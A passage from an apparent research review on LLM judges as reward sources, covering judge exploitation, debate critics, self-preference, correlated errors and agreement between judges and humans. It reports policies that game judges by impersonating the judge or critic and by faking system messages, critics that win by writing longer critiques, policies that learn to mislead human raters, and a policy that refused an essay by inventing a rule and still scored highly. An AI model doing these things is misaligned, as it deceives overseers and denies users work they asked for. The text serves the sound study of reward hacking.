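Having the judge answer first requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, it helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that can be checked for a match, so it doesn't suit essays, where two good answers on the same topic won't match. For hard prompts, Arena-Hard instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the two it receives, but the pairwise-trained Llama policy still won 86.2% of those comparisons.

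### A critic in front of a weaker judge

Another way to help a judge is to have a second model point out the policy's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

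In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first argued against the solution, and its reward was the share of votes against the policy. If six of the eight votes favoured the policy, the policy received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model acted as policy and critic, and learned from both roles. As an upper comparison, the researchers trained a policy on the correct answers.

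| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the correct answers, but that was only 2 percentage points. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with the critic, but with the judge alone it fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so training is much safer if accuracy levels off than if it falls.

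The baseline policy learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic, a trick much like the one in the Llama policy's refusals. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Two teams with different models and tasks found similar behaviour, which suggests that many judges struggle to separate an answer from comments about it.

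Pairwise judging made the problem worse here too. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline.

The study also suggests why such tricks work on prompts the policy has never seen. Training on correct answers raised the reward much more on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller when the policy was trained on the judge's votes. The researchers attribute this to the judge's weaknesses staying the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. Testing on held-out prompts, as gold-standard experiments do, therefore offers little protection against this kind of exploitation.

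#### Limits of the debate result

The critic may not be the only reason for the slower decline. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, so exploitation would probably have taken longer even without the critic. The comparison pools only three baseline runs and four debate runs, with a single run on the correct answers. The analysis treated several solutions to the same problem as independent, which makes the 2-point advantage look more certain than it is.

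The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every prompt, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems and sometimes used bold text and capital letters.

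### The judge's strength and its lead over the policy

A judge might resist exploitation because it is good at judging, or because it is more capable than the policy. If the difference in capability matters more, a fixed judge will become less reliable as policies improve, and researchers will have to keep replacing their gold-standard judges.

Most experiments can't separate these explanations, because giving the same policy a stronger judge also increases the judge's lead over the policy. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The policy exploited it sooner, which fits either explanation. Letting the policy rebut the critique nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge and one critique. Raychev and colleagues found that enlarging a judge helps even when it is already bigger than the policy,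 but this result is ambiguous for the same reason.

Wang chose two comparisons to separate them. In one, a 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy, in both size and skill, than a 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy. If the lead mattered most, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to be fooled. Instead, it reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, and its final depth was about twice as great. The second comparison also suggested that the lead did not matter most.

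This favours the judge's own strength as the explanation, but not conclusively. Across all 12 pairings, the two explanations were statistically indistinguishable. Wang also had no judge clearly weaker than its policy, because the one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

Another way to test how much the lead matters is to change the policy and keep the judge fixed. Comparisons of policy sizes by Gao and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues gave no clear answer. In Wang's results, the larger policy exploited one judge sooner and another later, and both results depended on the threshold used.

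#### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the risk of a policy fooling a judge depends on the particular combination of the two. This means the judge's overall strength may be the wrong thing to measure. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers the flaw. The paper therefore measures exposure, which is how often the policy writes a type of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

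Suppose a policy writes empty claims of correctness in 4% of its answers, and the judge accepts 60% of them. The policy also writes fake system messages in 0.5% of its answers, and the judge accepts 90% of those. In a training step with 256 answers, about six empty claims and about one fake message earn a reward. The policy should learn to write empty claims first, even though the judge is worse at rejecting fake messages.

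Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5B policy, seven judges and 14 known types of bad answer to maths problems. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The type of bad answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. Judges with higher static accuracy were, if anything, more likely to be exploited.

The policy wrote these bad answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so the researchers added them through fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy finds first among those it already encounters, but not how often policies encounter flaws naturally. How often a policy encounters a flaw also doesn't predict what happens later. In several runs, after one type of bad answer had spread, another type that the judge accepted more often replaced it.

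Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which fits Zhou's finding that the danger is greatest when accuracy is low. In a GRPO group of eight where the judge accepts 20% of answers on average, an accepted answer gets an adjusted reward of about 1.9. If the judge accepts 64%, an accepted answer gets only about 0.7. A bad answer that the judge accepts therefore changes the policy more when most honest attempts fail.

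Stronger judges can still have severe individual flaws. The largest judge in the study, a 35B Qwen model, rejected nearly all the bad answers but accepted one trivial non-answer on 85% of problems. A policy that happened to write that non-answer often enough would encounter the flaw.

#### Keeping a stronger judge out of training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source, unless something in the training prevents it. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a proxy for the ground truth.

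Keeping a gold-standard judge out of training only partly protects it from being fooled. In what was essentially this setup, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave high marks to a Llama policy's manipulative answers, even though the policy had never received a reward directly from either judge. Gpt-oss-120b has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy.

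## When is a comparison between weaker judges fair?

A gold-standard judge that a policy can fool might still be good enough for comparing proxy judges, provided it treats all the policies alike. Liu and colleagues chose their design because they considered it fairer than comparing judges as released. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All the proxy judges learn from the labels of one gold-standard judge.
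2. The same gold-standard judge scores all the policies.
3. The training runs differ only in the proxy judge.
4. Therefore, a difference in gold score comes from the proxy judges.

The first two premises are easy to satisfy, and Liu et al. and Raychev et al. both satisfied them. The third usually goes unstated and is much harder to satisfy, because two judges rarely differ in only one way.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only about a specific target, such as gpt-oss-120b's scores under one set of instructions. To conclude that judge A trains better policies than judge B, we must also assume that the gold-standard judge doesn't overrate A's policies more than it overrates B's.

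### When a proxy shares the gold-standard judge's quirks

Suppose the gold-standard judge overrates confident claims, and judge A learned this bias from the labels but judge B didn't. The policy trained against A therefore writes confident answers, which the gold-standard judge scores 3 points too high.

| | True quality | Shared bias | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained against A | 6 | 3 | 9 |
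| Policy trained against B | 7 | 0 | 7 |

A wins by 2 points, although its policy is worse by 1 point. The gap in gold scores is the gap in quality plus the gap in bias, so a bias that inflated both policies' scores by 3 points would not affect the comparison.

Using one labeller doesn't prevent this problem and may cause it. A copies the gold-standard judge more faithfully, so it does better in the experiment by copying the weakness too. In both 2026 studies of reasoning judges, the winning judges also shared the gold-standard judge's output format, which may have made its quirks easier to copy.

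Researchers can test for shared bias by having a judge that supplied no labels score the finished policies. Raychev and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in two of their settings. Qwen3-235B compared stories from the best checkpoint trained against each kind of judge, using 40 prompts per setting. The gold ratings imply that the gold-standard judge would prefer the policies trained against non-reasoning judges in about 60 of the 80 comparisons (about 68% in one setting and 82% in the other), while Qwen3-235B preferred them in 42.

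The 95% interval around that result runs from 42% to 63%, so the second judge's ratings show a much smaller advantage than the gold ratings imply, and possibly none. The second judge may not be the better one, since it came from the same model family, used different criteria and rated each pair in only one order. The ordering under the original gold-standard judge is unchanged, but the evidence doesn't establish that non-reasoning judges train policies to write better stories.

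### Favouritism between related models

A judge may also favour text from models related to it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge grades models trained on its output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of the smaller models Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting "students" against each other on two benchmarks.

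The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher, w₁, with its win rate under the rival student's teacher, w₂:

leakage = (w₁ − m) / m, where m = (w₁ + w₂)/2

The researchers averaged this over the two students in each pair. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its leakage score is 20%. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

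| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series | 2.8% |

Leakage wasn't universal. Between the students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero.

Style seems to have affected the teachers' judgments even though they were about as accurate as random guessing at identifying their students' answers. A small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

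In a gold-standard experiment, the policies learn from the judge's verdicts rather than its own answers. Li and colleagues tested a similar setup by using DPO to train students on each teacher's verdicts about other models' answers, and found leakage of only 5.2%.

Some leakage is intended in a gold-standard experiment, because the policies are supposed to learn the labeller's preferences. A comparison becomes unfair if one proxy passes on more of the labeller's irrelevant habits than another. This could have happened in the study by Liu and colleagues, where the reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's writing and the non-reasoning judges learned only from its scores. But the policies never saw that writing, so the 23.6% figure doesn't apply here.

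#### Self-preference

Judges can also favour their own answers without such training. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which.

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the effect on a subset of questions, where it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown.

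This needn't mean the models judged wrongly. A model with a preference for short answers will tend to both write them and rank them highly. The researchers had not finished a blinded review by physicians, so the study shows how the judges differ but not which is right.

A careless measurement can also create the appearance of favouritism or hide real favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four open model families, with no judge rating its own answers. Qwen's judge looked biased because it chose Qwen answers in 62% of their comparisons and other families' answers in 46%. Yi's judge looked fair because it chose Yi answers and other families' answers about equally often.

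But the other judges also chose Qwen's answers more often than Yi's, 54.4% of the time compared with 42.1%. Yi's own judge chose Yi's answers 49.7% of the time. The Qwen and Yi judges therefore each chose their own family's answers 7.6 points more often than the other judges did. Across the four families, the corrected effect was between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

Tasks with checkable answers can show whether such preferences are errors. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge that Liu and colleagues used. On a coding benchmark, the judge wrongly marked tests as passed about six times as often for its own failing code as for unrelated models' failing code. It showed no self-preference on a medical benchmark, but the reference there was only a majority vote of models, including gpt-oss-120b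 itself.

Some apparent self-preference comes from hard questions. A model that answers a question wrongly will probably also struggle to judge other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred that answer too. Their uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

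The style of the text may also matter. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the influence of style in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having models judge selections instead of written answers. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When a judge was told that a selection was its own, it gave a higher score, whether or not that was true.

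#### Correlated errors

Unrelated models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

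Such similarity is associated with higher scores. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). For every judge, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores than their accuracy explained. This is a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

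Choosing a gold-standard judge from another developer avoids obvious model-family relationships but doesn't remove all shared errors. The same is true of using a panel of judges from several families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

A gold judge's constant favouritism cancels out when researchers compare proxy judges. If gpt-oss-120b gives every answer in Llama's usual style an extra half point, two policies that both start from Llama-3.1-8B get the same bonus. This favouritism distorts the comparison only if one proxy moves its policy closer to the favoured style than the other does. Researchers should therefore compare only policies trained from the same starting policy. They can also rewrite the finished answers in a neutral style and check whether the ranking changes.

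### Unequal budgets

Two judges trained on the same number of labels may still have received different amounts of information. A score from 0 to 9 carries at most 3.3 bits. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on the explanation behind each score as well, and at high effort each explanation was probably about a thousand tokens long.

The reasoning judges did better only when they could learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning. This matters to developers who use human labels, because people usually give a verdict without writing out their thinking.

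The number of labels can also differ by accident. When Liu and colleagues tested reasoning effort, they kept a low- or medium-effort example only if the gold-standard judge's decision matched its decision at high effort. This gave all the judges the same target, but it left about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and 165,000 for the medium-effort one.

The difference in the number of training examples probably mattered little. Under the data law that Aouad and colleagues proposed, it would change the largest achievable gain by only about 1%. But that estimate doesn't account for difficulty, and the filter may also have removed many difficult examples. Training every judge on only the examples that passed at all three levels of effort would have removed the differences in both number and difficulty.

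The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were much less equal in compute. One pass of supervised fine-tuning took about 80 GPU-hours, and the non-reasoning judges needed one or two passes. The reasoning judges needed two or three, followed by reinforcement learning that took another 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours. During policy training, the reasoning judges occupied 32 GPUs, as many as the policy. A developer could use the same compute for a larger non-reasoning judge or an ensemble, so the study doesn't show that reasoning is the best use of a fixed budget.

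An inequality between judges can strengthen a result if it favours the judge that loses. Liu and colleagues trained non-reasoning judges with up to 14 billion parameters but limited reasoning judges to 8 billion because of the cost. Policies trained against a 4B reasoning judge still reached higher final gold scores than those trained against the 14B non-reasoning judge, so size can't explain the reasoning judge's success. Similarly, the non-reasoning judges that usually won in the October study were cheaper to run than the reasoning judges.

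Matching judges by size differs from matching whole systems by size, which also counts the policy's parameters. Raychev and colleagues fixed the combined size of policy and judge at 12 billion parameters. With a non-reasoning judge, giving 8 billion to the policy produced a higher gold rating than giving 8 billion to the judge (1645, compared with 1513). With a reasoning judge, giving 8 billion to the judge was better (1488, compared with 1402). The non-reasoning judge still produced the higher rating when each judge had its better split. The judges' training also differed, so this ranking applies to the complete recipes rather than to reasoning alone.

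### Choosing which checkpoint to report

Researchers often report the policy checkpoint with the highest gold score. This makes the gold-standard judge part of training, since it selects the policy as well as scoring it. Like best-of-n, this selection favours checkpoints that exploit the judge. In the study by Liu and colleagues, it would favour the late checkpoints of the policies trained against reasoning judges, because those policies had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b by then.

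Random error in the ratings also raises the peak. Raychev and colleagues rated about 47 checkpoints per run. If a policy's true quality never changed and each rating had an independent random error, the highest rating would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the true quality. That is 44 Elo points if the standard deviation is 20, and 89 if it is 40. A judge whose policy has noisier ratings would therefore gain an unfair advantage, though the advantage would be smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

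Reporting a fixed step avoids this selection, but the choice of step can decide the winner. Adding step 450 to the comparison by Raychev and colleagues of fine-tuned and untuned 4B reasoning judges shows how sensitive the result is:

| Checkpoint reported | Policy trained against fine-tuned judge | Policy trained against untuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gold rating | 803 | 542 |
| Step 450 | 577 | 414 |
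| Step 460 | 501 | 542 |

The order reversed in ten steps. Choosing by the training judge's ratings would have been no better. Between steps 320 and 460, the fine-tuned judge's rating of its policy rose from 1808 to 1971, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

The advantage of non-reasoning judges in the same study depends less on whether policies are compared at their peak or at the end of training. Their average lead grew from 126 points at the peak to about 196 at the end, because the policies trained against them declined less. Reporting the peak therefore understated the difference for a developer who always trains to the end.

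Researchers can remove most of the luck by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. The gold-standard judge still plays a part in training, so they should also report a checkpoint chosen without it, such as the last one. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of AI agents for machine learning, reported the final checkpoint of every run and didn't select runs or checkpoints by their test results.

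### Single runs

Two runs with the same judge can produce different policies, because the random seed affects the order of the prompts and the answers the policy samples. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on two kinds of reward with three seeds each. With the accuracy reward, the effect of interest was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the three seeds. A researcher who had run only the second seed would have reported an effect in the opposite direction from the other two, and each result would have looked statistically significant by itself.

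Whether a ranking holds across seeds can depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a variant of GRPO with the ordinary version on competition maths problems. With one attempt per problem, the variant solved more in the main run (8.6% compared with 7.6%) but slightly fewer with both of the other seeds. With 256 attempts per problem, it led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

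Pairing runs by seed makes the comparison more precise, since both methods see the training data in the same order. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) paired two training methods this way and found leads of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, for an average of 3.15 with a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65. With only three pairs, the interval excludes zero only if the average lead is more than about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the individual leads.

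For proxy judges, repeating the policy training isn't enough, because chance also affects how each judge turns out. Suppose randomness in training the judge and randomness in training the policy each shift the gold score by a standard deviation of 0.3. If researchers train one judge and three policies against it, the average has a standard error of

√(0.3² + 0.3²/3) ≈ 0.35

If they train three copies of the judge and one policy against each, it is

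√((0.3² + 0.3²)/3) ≈ 0.24

The second plan accounts for both sources of random variation with the same number of policy runs. The only extra work is training two more judges.

Large, repeated effects are convincing even without this. In the study by Liu and colleagues, all twelve combinations of starting policy and non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking, which chance in training a single judge or policy can't explain. The eight comparisons by Raychev and colleagues, which used one run per judge, are less secure. A new seed could easily reverse the lead of 41 Elo points in one of them, but probably wouldn't reverse the lead of 302.

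## How well does the gold-standard judge stand in for people?

People may dislike a trained policy's answers for two reasons. The proxy judge may copy the gold-standard judge badly, or the gold-standard judge may itself disagree with people. The two gaps add up:

proxy score − human score = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − human score)

Suppose a policy's answers average 9 from the proxy judge and 8 from the gold-standard judge, but would average 5 from people. An experiment with no human ratings would measure the 1-point gap between the judges and miss the 3-point gap between the gold-standard judge and people. Gao and colleagues said the main limitation of their work was that their setup didn't include this second gap.

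The errors also compound on individual verdicts. The gold-standard judge of Raychev and colleagues matched readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, and their 4B reasoning judge matched the gold-standard judge on 83%. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the 4B judge matches readers' votes about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.79 + 0.17 × 0.21), either by agreeing with the gold-standard judge when it matches the votes or by disagreeing with it when it doesn't.

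### The same methods with simulated and human raters

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest test of the gap between model and human judgement. It used OpenAI models to simulate crowdworkers and ran the same training methods twice, once with simulated raters supplying the preferences and scoring the finished policies, and once with people doing both.

The starting model was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with answers. Raters compared pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the methods trained on those preferences. Each policy then answered 805 test instructions, and raters compared its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. These are the percentages of comparisons each policy won:

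| Method | Simulated raters | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n winners) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, no preferences | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes four existing models, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, which are so far apart in quality that almost any rater would order them correctly. Without them, the correlation was 0.94.

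With only six methods left, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. The swapped pair was the starting model and the one fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the swap could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that simulated raters can pick out the better training method, at least for simple requests and one base model. But Dubois and colleagues compared training methods and didn't test whether a ranking of proxy judges would also hold with people. The best settings also differed, with the KL penalty that worked with human preferences ten times as large as the one that worked with simulated preferences.

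### Thirteen raters and a quarter of the labels flipped

The simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with it on 66%. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. Dubois and colleagues still used a pool of 13 simulated raters, because a single prompt is much more consistent than people.

Five of the 13 used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, with different prompts and examples. Two of the GPT-4 raters had instructions to favour longer or shorter answers. For the training labels, the researchers also flipped a quarter of the verdicts at random. If the pool would choose answer A with probability p, the label favours A with probability

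0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A preference of 80% becomes 65%, and 50% stays at 50%. The flips therefore weaken preferences without reversing them.

The researchers measured variability as how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the pool with flips, 26% for the pool without them and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt.

This variability changed the results. With both human labels and the noisy pool, the policies' win rates rose and then fell as their proxy scores increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rates never fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A researcher who chose the rater with the highest agreement would have picked the wrong method and missed the overoptimization.

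Further tests with best-of-n sampling showed that the flips caused most of this effect. Without flips, the 13 raters produced no decline. However, Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimization, so they partly tuned the simulation to match people.

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels. Human labels are noisier and make a worse proxy judge, so a policy trained on them will probably peak earlier than one trained on a consistent judge's labels. A developer who uses human labels may therefore need to stop training before the step at which the gold score peaks in experiments like the March 2026 study, which ran gpt-oss-120b at temperature 0.

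The noisy pool's labels were also bad for training a real product, even though the noisy simulation correctly ranked PPO as the best method. When people rated the policies, the PPO policy trained on the pool's labels won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the starting model's 44%. A PPO policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%.

### Why rankings can hold while scores mislead

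Agreement of 65% on individual pairs seems too low for such similar rankings, but many errors average out. Suppose people prefer a policy's answer to the baseline's on a share w of prompts, and a judge agrees with them 65% of the time whichever answer is better. The judge's win rate for the policy is then

0.65w + 0.35(1 − w) = 0.35 + 0.3w

Two policies with human win rates of 60% and 50% get win rates of 53% and 50% from the judge. The judge ranks them in the same order as people do, but the gap is 3 points instead of 10.

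A very consistent judge can have the opposite effect. If 60% of people prefer policy A's answer on each prompt, A's human win rate is 60%, but a judge that always picks the answer the majority prefers gives A a win rate of 100%.

Claims about the order of policies are safer than claims about their scores. In *AlpacaFarm*, human and simulated raters both ranked PPO as the best training method, but the PPO policy beat Davinci003 when people judged and lost to it when the simulated raters did. The simulated raters also gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79.0%, compared with 69.8% from people, perhaps partly because they tended to prefer answers from the model they were built on.

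Frontier models show the same pattern. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions about European executive decisions and grade six models' answers. DeepSeek v4-Pro graded the same answers with the same five-point rubric and put the models in the same order. But the experts' averages ran from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Claude Fable 5, while the judge's ran from 2.72 to 4.54. With a pass mark of 3, the experts would pass Mistral Large but the judge would fail it.

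The judge can even rank two policies in the wrong order if its errors favour one of them. Suppose people prefer policy A's answers to the baseline's on 45% of prompts, and policy B's on 50%. The judge always agrees with people about B, but on a fifth of the prompts where A should lose, a trick in A's answer makes the judge prefer it. A's measured win rate is then 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55, or 56%, ahead of B's 50%. This judge ranks the policies wrongly despite agreeing with people on about 94% of all comparisons, whereas the judge with 65% agreement ranked its two policies correctly.

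### Strong judges compared with people

Many studies report that a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses three software benchmarks to show that this comparison is easy to get wrong.

In one benchmark, six people and GPT-4 rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for changes to their code. GPT-4's ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 with the median of the six human ratings. That is slightly below the 0.78 that He and colleagues found when they compared each person with the median of the other five. The people had an alpha of only 0.69 with one another, but that figure isn't comparable with GPT-4's, because a median of six ratings is less noisy than any one person's ratings and so is easier to match.

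Judges can also appear to do well on the items that people dispute most, because choosing items on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look unreliable and almost anyone else look better. On code summaries where the human raters disagreed, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at judging whether a summary was complete. But when the researchers put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other raters disagreed, that person appeared to have an even larger lead than GPT-4-turbo.

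With the fairer baseline, the best judges from the original studies scored below people in all nine overall comparisons, although one of the differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also mostly scored below people, and none was consistently better than the older judges. A newer or more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better substitute for human raters.

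*EuroExec* had a more favourable result. For each question, Arnal and colleagues compared rankings of the six answers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and an individual expert, depending on the grading method, but only 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts.

The researchers consider this an artefact of the judge's exaggerated scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because tau depends only on the order of the answers. The judge may simply have been more consistent than the experts. A grader who always ranked the six models by their general ability, without reading the answers, might also agree with each expert better than the experts agree with one another. So this high agreement doesn't show that the judge noticed what was good or bad about a particular answer.

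A judge can also match people's average score while disagreeing with them about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, with scores from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.67 for sticking to the source documents, and humans gave 1.63. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.40, so they often disagreed about which answers deserved high scores. GPT-5.4 was more lenient about correctness, averaging 1.44 to the humans' 1.24, and kappa was 0.14.

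Some results are much better. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a judge's scores for answers about public policy correlated at 0.87 with those of doctoral candidates in the field, and 94% of the judge's scores were within one point of theirs. How well a judge matches people depends on the task and the criteria, so a good result in one domain is weak evidence about another.

### Answers from trained policies

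A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may stop agreeing with them on answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge. Few studies have used human raters to check this.

In the study by Raychev and colleagues, no person rated the trained policies' stories. The only outside check was a small test with a second model, Qwen3-235B. It ranked the policies trained against non-reasoning judges higher in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The gold judge's ratings implied about 27 and 33 of 40, respectively.

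Chance in the choice of prompts wouldn't easily explain either shortfall. But the second model may have had the same preference as the gold-standard judge and applied it less reliably. If it agreed with the gold-standard judge on 65% of pairs, with errors unrelated to the policy, we would expect 46 wins out of 80 instead of 60. We can't tell from this check whether the gold-standard judge overrated the winning policies or the second model was noisy. Human ratings of the same stories would be more informative.

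Two studies had people rate a policy's answers. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated the sentencing factors that a Qwen3-8B policy had extracted from 200 cases. Qwen3-32B's ratings correlated with the experts' combined ratings better than GPT-4o's did, and almost as well as the experts' ratings correlated with one another. The researchers then chose Qwen3-32B to provide rewards. The experts presumably did their rating before the policy was trained against Qwen3-32B, so the study doesn't show whether the agreement lasted through training.

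*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared judges with people before and after reinforcement learning, using 100 answers from each stage. Agreement rose for most judges, reaching 95% for Qwen2.5-72B, and no judge accepted an answer that people rejected. The researchers suggest that training made the answers more definite and so easier to grade.

This is encouraging, but the questions were short and factual, and the grading instructions came from a benchmark with known correct answers. A policy has little chance to persuade a judge that only compares a name or date with the correct one. The sample is also small. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers would often make no such mistake among 100 answers.

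Open-ended requests give a policy much more room to persuade the judge. The Llama policy that refused to write an essay and invented a rule to justify the refusal got a 9 from gpt-oss-120b, but a person who wanted the essay would immediately notice it was missing. Comparing the judge with people on answers from before training would not have revealed this disagreement, because the policy hadn't yet learned to justify refusals this way.

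### When people are misled

When the gold-standard judge disagrees with people, the judge isn't always wrong. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated raters did so 64% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling increased the average length of the answers from 278 characters to 570. Some of the agreement between human and simulated rankings may therefore reflect a shared preference for long answers.

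Policies may also learn to exploit people's weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems, where they could check the answers independently. For the stories, the policy chose one of two answers and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. For the programs, raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

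| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

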